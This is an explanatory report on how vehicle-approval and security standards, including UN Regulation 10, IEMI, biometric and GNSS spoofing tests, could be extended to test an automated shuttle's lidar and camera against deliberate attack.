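Neither document is binding. The NIS Cooperation Group's *ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox* (2026) describes itself as advisory, although it can help authorities enforce the supply-chain duties in the EU's NIS 2 Directive. Those duties bind vehicle manufacturers, but they mainly concern the networks and information systems that a company uses in its own work, so they are unlikely to lead to tests of a lidar's amplifier.

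Stronger rules may follow, because in January 2026 the Commission proposed a framework for trusted supply chains as part of a revised Cybersecurity Act. The Portuguese trade agency, Portugal Global, reports in *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security* that the framework would focus on non-technical risks such as foreign interference. Such rules could keep a sensor from a hostile state's supplier out of the shuttle. They would be less useful against a corrupt employee at a trusted supplier or a repair workshop, and Wang and colleagues list both among the possible ways to insert a Trojan.

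## Testing a sensor against interference and against an attacker

Vehicle type approval already includes the strongest form of coverage, a test with a specified signal and a pass criterion, but only for radio interference. UN Regulation 10 requires immunity tests, which check that a vehicle keeps working under specified electromagnetic interference. The test signals imitate ordinary transmitters such as mobile phones, so a vehicle can pass and still be vulnerable to a signal designed to deceive its sensors. The tests do not use laser light or sound.

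Laboratories test face recognition, fingerprint readers and satellite navigation against deliberate deception. Their methods suggest how a test for the hospital shuttle's lidar and camera could work.

### How an immunity test runs

UNECE's *Regulation No 10 of the Economic Commission for Europe* (2012) describes the test for a whole vehicle. For the shuttle, it would run roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer and the test organisation agree on which functions to run, which to monitor and what counts as a failure.
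2. The laboratory measures the field from its antenna at an empty reference point, then puts the vehicle there and transmits with the same settings.
3. The vehicle's wheels turn at a steady 50 km/h, usually on rollers, with the headlights and wipers on. A separate run includes braking.
4. The antenna transmits at one frequency after another, from 20 to 2,000 megahertz (MHz). The field has to reach 30 volts per metre over more than 90% of that range and at least 25 everywhere.
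5. Cameras or microphones monitor the vehicle. It fails if, for example, its speed changes by more than 10%, the wipers stop, an airbag fires or an automatic door opens.

Below 800 MHz, the signal's strength rises and falls 1,000 times a second. Above 800 MHz, it is on for 577 microseconds in every 4,600, about an eighth of the time. This pattern matches a GSM mobile phone, which transmits in one of eight time slots.

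A simple formula shows what 30 volts per metre means in practice. If P is the transmitter's effective power in watts, including the gain of its antenna, the field E at a distance of d metres is roughly:

E = √(30P) / d

A transmitter needs 750 watts to produce the test field from 5 metres away, but only 7.5 watts from half a metre. Passing the test therefore gives fairly strong assurance against a distant transmitter, but much less against one held next to the sensor.

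Manufacturers can also have components tested separately, using methods from the ISO 11452 series. In one method, the laboratory induces a current of 60 milliamps in the component's cables instead of exposing the component to an electromagnetic field. If every relevant component has its own approval and the manufacturer installs each one as specified, the vehicle can be approved without being tested as a whole.

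The regulation has changed since 2012. A version called the 06 series took effect on 15 October 2019 (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 10*, 2019). It kept the same field strengths and frequency range, according to the Spanish text in the official gazette, BOE. The 07 series followed in June 2025, but the 06 series will remain usable for years. Countries may refuse new approvals under the 06 series from September 2029 (Applus+ IDIADA, *New Series 07 of Amendments to UN R10 Regulation on Electromagnetic Compatibility*, 2025).

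### What an attacker can change

An immunity test samples the interference that a vehicle is likely to meet, whereas an attacker can search for the signal that the vehicle handles worst. One thing to search for is the frequency. If the manufacturer supplies full results from an accredited laboratory, the test organisation may confirm them at a smaller set of frequencies, and UNECE lists 16 as an example. Suppose the shuttle's lidar has a weakness that appears only within a band 20 MHz wide. The 16 frequencies could reveal it in at most this much of the range:

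16 × 20 = 320 MHz, or 16%

Finding it elsewhere would depend on the manufacturer's own tests.

Some weaknesses lie above the tested range. Xiao and colleagues explain that a wire picks up radio waves especially well when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long, which is 3.75 centimetres at 2,000 MHz. The 07 series raises the upper limit to 6 gigahertz (GHz), where a quarter of a wavelength is 1.25 centimetres, so the test should be better at revealing interference picked up by short wires inside a sensor. The Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) gives robustness to modern mobile services, not to attacks, as the reason for the change. Car radars commonly operate at around 77 GHz, almost 13 times the new limit, so no test signal resembles a forged radar echo.

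An attacker can also choose the waveform. In the radio attacks on lidars described earlier, a suitably modulated signal produced thousands of false points. A tone that varies 1,000 times a second might only add noise to the same circuit. The 07 series adds pulses that imitate radar in selected frequency bands, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *Key Changes in ECE R.10 Revision 007* (2025), but the set of test waveforms is still fixed. Xiao and colleagues describe attack signals by physical kind, amplitude, frequency and waveform, and consider the possible combinations virtually infinite.

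An attacker can choose when to transmit, whereas the laboratory works through the frequencies regardless of what the sensors need to detect at the time. The attacker can also transmit for longer than the laboratory does. If the laboratory spends two seconds on each frequency, it will not activate a hardware Trojan that needs a four-second signal. The UN's working group on the regulation discussed a minimum time per frequency in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

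The attacker's position is the easiest of these choices for a laboratory to deal with. In the 2012 text, the vehicle normally faces a fixed antenna that transmits vertically polarised radio waves, whose electric field points up and down. An attacker at the roadside can transmit from the side or rotate their own antenna to change the polarisation. For components, the 07 series permits testing in a reverberation chamber, a metal room where the waves reflect off the walls and reach the component from many directions. Applus+ Laboratories expects this to produce a more uniform field and more repeatable results, but manufacturers may still use the older methods instead.

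Regulation 10 also has a looser pass rule for radio receivers. If the test signal falls within the band a receiver is designed to pick up, a loss of function "does not necessarily lead to fail criteria". This is sensible for a car radio, which cannot filter out a strong signal on its own channel. But GPS uses 1,575 MHz, which is within the tested range, so the shuttle could lose its GPS position during the test and still pass.

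The UNECE regulation defines an electromagnetic disturbance as "any electromagnetic phenomenon" that may degrade a vehicle's performance. This includes a laser beam, but the regulation's test does not cover light. A typical lidar wavelength of 905 nanometres corresponds to about 330,000 GHz, some 55,000 times the upper limit of the newest test. Sound is not electromagnetic, so the definition excludes it. Manufacturers do test vehicle parts for vibration, but these tests simulate engines and rough roads, not a loudspeaker tuned to a gyroscope's resonant frequency.

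### Automated driving in the test chamber

An interference test shows how a vehicle function responds only if that function is running during the test. The older failure criteria cover things such as speed, lights and wipers, but not whether the vehicle still detects pedestrians. The 07 series adds failure criteria for automated driving systems, and Applus+ IDIADA summarises their aim as keeping the vehicle in a safe mode during the test.

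Two supplements from 2026 go further. The first, adopted in March, added missing criteria for automated driving during the braking test (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 2 to the 07 series of amendments* (2025)). The second, which the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted in June, creates an "Active ADS Mode", in which the automated driving system must be operating (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 3 to the 07 series of amendments* (2026)). The proposal behind it also revised the list of protected functions to account for sensor performance (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a revised Supplement to the 07 series of amendments* (2026)).

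These changes bring the test much closer to perception, but a test chamber contains no road, traffic or pedestrians, and an automated driving system may refuse to start there. The supplement therefore allows alternative methods. A proposal to the working group's September meeting suggests several, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Conducting the ADS Active Test Specified in Annex 6*. They would give very different evidence about the shuttle's lidar:

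- **Simulated inputs to the sensors.** Equipment in the chamber gives the lidar something to detect. Interference with the lidar's circuits can then affect the shuttle's driving, so this is the most informative method.
- **Simulated sensor outputs.** The laboratory feeds recorded driving data into the software in place of the sensors' own data. Interference with the lidar can no longer change what the software receives.
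- **Automated driving switched off.** The vehicle passes if there are no communication errors, freezes, shutdowns or other malfunctions. This would catch a lidar that shuts down, but could miss one that reports slightly wrong distances.

The same proposal would allow the laboratory to modify the vehicle's software to activate automated driving. That may be unavoidable, but the tested software would then differ from the software on the road. Another proposal to the meeting, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to introduce provisions concerning "functional test configuration"*, would have the manufacturer and the test organisation agree on the conditions, with the regulation's tables as guidance, so two shuttles could pass rather different tests.

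### Standards on intentional interference

Engineers call a deliberate radio attack on electronics intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines it as the malicious generation of electromagnetic energy "introducing noise or signals into electric and electronic systems" to disrupt, confuse or damage them. The word "confuse" extends the definition to attacks that leave a lidar working but make it report false distances.

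IEC 61000-4-36 describes how to test equipment and systems against intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI). Unlike an ordinary immunity test, it starts from the transmitters that an attacker might use. IEC 61000-2-13 describes high-power environments, with fields above 100 volts per metre. Both documents are useful for control rooms, data centres and other installations whose owners fear sabotage. The International Telecommunication Union has a similar guide for telecommunications equipment, ITU-T K.81. But a manufacturer has to use these documents only if a customer or regulator requires it. Regulation 10 bases its vehicle immunity test on the ISO 11451 series instead.

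A vehicle that passed a test for intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI) could still be open to subtler attacks. The test uses strong pulses to check whether electronics fail or suffer damage, but a much weaker signal with the right waveform might shift the points a lidar measures without causing any fault.

Military aviation offers an example of how to bring IEMI into security rules. Ministero della Difesa's *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (2020), guidance for certifying Italian military aircraft, counts both IEMI and IUEI, civil aviation's term for an attack, as cyber threats. It quotes the European standard ED-202A as excluding "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming" from IUEI. GPS spoofing probably counts as an attack under that wording. The Italian authority keeps this exclusion but covers deliberate interference as IEMI, so engineers still have to consider it. Civil regulators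 could do the same without rewriting their definition, although engineers do not normally use IEMI to include lasers or sound.

### How laboratories test fake faces and fingerprints

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is a standard for testing biometric systems, which identify people by their faces, fingerprints or other features, against attacks made in front of the sensor. These are known as presentation attacks. A tester might hold up a photograph, wear a mask or press a silicone fingerprint onto a reader, and record how often the system accepts the fake as genuine.

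The main result is the attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER. For each type of fake:

APCER = fakes classified as genuine / fakes presented

Suppose a laboratory tests a face-recognition lock on the door of the hospital's pharmacy:

| Type of fake | Attempts | Classified as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Video on a screen | 400 | 8 | 2% |
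| Silicone mask | 100 | 18 | 18% |

The error rate across all 900 attempts is only 3.3%, but an attacker who knew the lock's weakness would use a mask and succeed about one time in six. Reporting the error rate for each type of attack makes that weakness visible and prevents a manufacturer from improving the average by adding attacks that the lock easily rejects.

The laboratory also measures how often the system mistakes genuine people for fakes, because a system that rejected everyone would otherwise look perfect. If the system rejects 30 of 1,000 genuine attempts, this error rate is 3%.

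ISO/IEC 30107-3 leaves the maximum error rate to organisations that certify products, such as the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords. Separating the test method from the limit is useful because the acceptable risk may differ between a hospital pharmacy and a mobile phone.

The standard does not cover data that an attacker injects behind the sensor, for instance by replacing a phone's camera feed with a deepfake video. The European standards body CEN published a separate document on these injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024. The shuttle would likewise need separate tests for attacks on its sensors and for forged data on the camera cable.

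The biometric standard shows that successful attacks can be counted in a standard way even when the variety of attacks is unlimited. The comparison with the shuttle is imperfect, however. A camera records a mask accurately, so the mask is strictly a scene attack. A face-recognition system also only has to accept or reject a person, whereas the shuttle has to keep driving safely while it checks whether its data are false.

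### Testing satellite receivers

Attacks on satellite navigation are closer to the shuttle's problem because the attacker manipulates a measurement. The European standard EN 16803-3, from 2020, covers the security of satellite positioning equipment in road transport, including its response to jamming and spoofing. Under the standard, testers record signals and replay them in a laboratory, so they can subject every receiver to the same attack without transmitting false signals outdoors.

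Researchers at the University of Texas had already published recordings for this purpose in 2012. Their Texas Spoofing Test Battery contained six attacks, four on a stationary receiver and two on a moving one. Some of the false signals were much stronger than the real ones, and others had almost the same strength, which makes them harder to notice. But a recorded attack cannot adapt to the receiver's response, so it is probably easier to resist than a live attack by a skilled attacker.

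A test also needs a scale for the results. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Resilient PNT Conformance Framework* (2022), voluntary guidance on positioning, navigation and timing equipment, defines four levels:

1. The equipment recovers after the attack ends.
2. It also provides a position or time during the attack, possibly with unlimited error.
3. It keeps the error within a limit.
4. Its performance does not deteriorate.

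For the shuttle, Level 2 could be more dangerous than having no position, because the software might rely on a position that was 50 metres wrong. Level 3 would be useful if the limit were small enough to keep the shuttle in its lane.

The limit should apply to the position error, not to the time a receiver takes to raise an alarm. Suppose the receiver always detects spoofing after five seconds. If the false position drifts at 0.1 metres a second, the error is only half a metre by then. At 1 metre a second, it is 5 metres, and the shuttle may already be on the pavement.

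### What a lidar or camera test would have to fix

An equivalent test for perception would have to specify the attack precisely enough for different laboratories to get similar results. This table gives illustrative values for an attack that hides a pedestrian from the shuttle's lidar.

| Choice | Possible specification |
|---|---|
| Attacker's equipment | Pulses at the lidar's wavelength, with a stated rate and a stated intensity at the lidar's window |
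| Attacker's knowledge | The lidar's model and published specifications, but not the shuttle's software |
| Distance and angle | From the roadside, 10, 30 and 70 metres ahead |
| Motion | The shuttle drives at 20 km/h while a pedestrian dummy crosses its path |
| Timing | The attack starts when the shuttle is 30 metres from the dummy and continues until it stops or hits it |
| Comparison | The same runs without the laser |
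| Number of trials | 59 for each combination of attack and conditions |
| Criterion for passing | The shuttle stops before the dummy in every run |

Specifying the laser's intensity at the lidar's window follows the practice of immunity tests, which set the field strength at the vehicle instead of the transmitter's power. A laboratory could then use any suitable laser. Distance would still matter, because an attacker further away would find it harder to aim, and the angle to the lidar would change more slowly. For a camera, the test would need to fix the light's brightness at the lens, its colour and any flicker.

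Testers need comparison runs without an attack because a perception system can fail on its own, as one detector often did in the lidar tests on a moving car. A laboratory that skipped these runs would attribute every missed detection to the attack.

The number of trials determines how much a perfect result proves. If the shuttle really failed in 5% of runs, it would have a less than 5% chance of getting through 59 runs without a failure:

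0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

Passing all 59 runs therefore supports a failure rate below 5% with about 95% confidence, under those test conditions. Sato and colleagues made four runs at each speed. Four successful runs would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The laboratory would need 299 runs without a failure to support a rate below 1%.

Testing three attacks at three speeds, with 59 runs each, would take 531 runs, or almost 90 hours at 10 minutes a run. Simulation could help the laboratory choose the most dangerous conditions to test on a real vehicle.

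The pass criterion should apply to the whole vehicle. A test of the lidar alone might count how many points survive the attack, but the shuttle could lose every point and still stop safely using its camera. It could also detect the flood of pulses and brake at once. Both responses protect the pedestrian, and a manufacturer should be free to choose either.

A second criterion has to limit unnecessary braking, just as biometric testers count the genuine people a system rejects. Otherwise the manufacturer could pass by making the shuttle stop at every reflection. The laboratory could run the shuttle on an empty road in sunshine, rain and the light of other vehicles' lidars, and count the stops. For attacks that create false objects, the criterion might limit how hard the shuttle brakes, to protect standing passengers.

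UN Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to test their security measures, so authorities could ask for such a test without a new legal duty, but they would first need an agreed procedure. The French project PRISSMA, which ran from April 2021 to April 2024, worked on part of this problem. It included work on validating the security of transport systems that use AI, as Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues explain in *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*.

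The project team first described a generic automated transport system, including its vehicles, roadside equipment, control centre and users. They then listed the data and functions that need protection, surveyed known threats, including those to sensors that observe the surroundings, and selected the threats for which the project should provide ways to assess countermeasures. This order makes sense because a laboratory has to decide which attacks matter before it can specify their strength and distance.

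The choice of which security properties to protect can still leave out an attack. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues list only integrity as a security need for sensor data, but list both integrity and availability for satellite time and position. Blinding a camera mainly affects the availability of its images. A tester who worked only from that list might check whether the images can be falsified but not whether the shuttle can cope without them.

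### Designing to the test

A common objection to a fixed test is that manufacturers will design for it. If the procedure always used the same pulse rate, a lidar maker could filter out that rate and leave the sensor vulnerable to slightly faster pulses. Volkswagen went further with official emissions tests, programming diesel cars to recognise them and to run their exhaust controls fully only under test conditions.

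The objection is especially serious for security tests, because a published procedure would tell attackers which signals manufacturers had prepared for.

The laboratory can reduce the problem by publishing the range of each setting and choosing the exact values at random on the day. Suppose a manufacturer has protected its lidar against 90% of the variants within the range. Its chance of passing 20 randomly chosen variants is:

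0.9²⁰ = 12%

If a laboratory chose the attack settings at random, the manufacturer would find it safer to fix the underlying weakness than to guess the settings. But random choice makes results harder to compare, since one shuttle may happen to face easier attacks than another. A laboratory could use a fixed set of attacks to compare shuttles and a random set to discourage narrow fixes.

Neither set would include an attack that nobody has thought of. To find such attacks, the manufacturer could give skilled testers the vehicle and a fixed amount of time to attack its sensors however they choose. The results would depend on the testers' skill, which makes them a poor basis for a pass mark, but any attack that worked could be added to the next version of the standard test.
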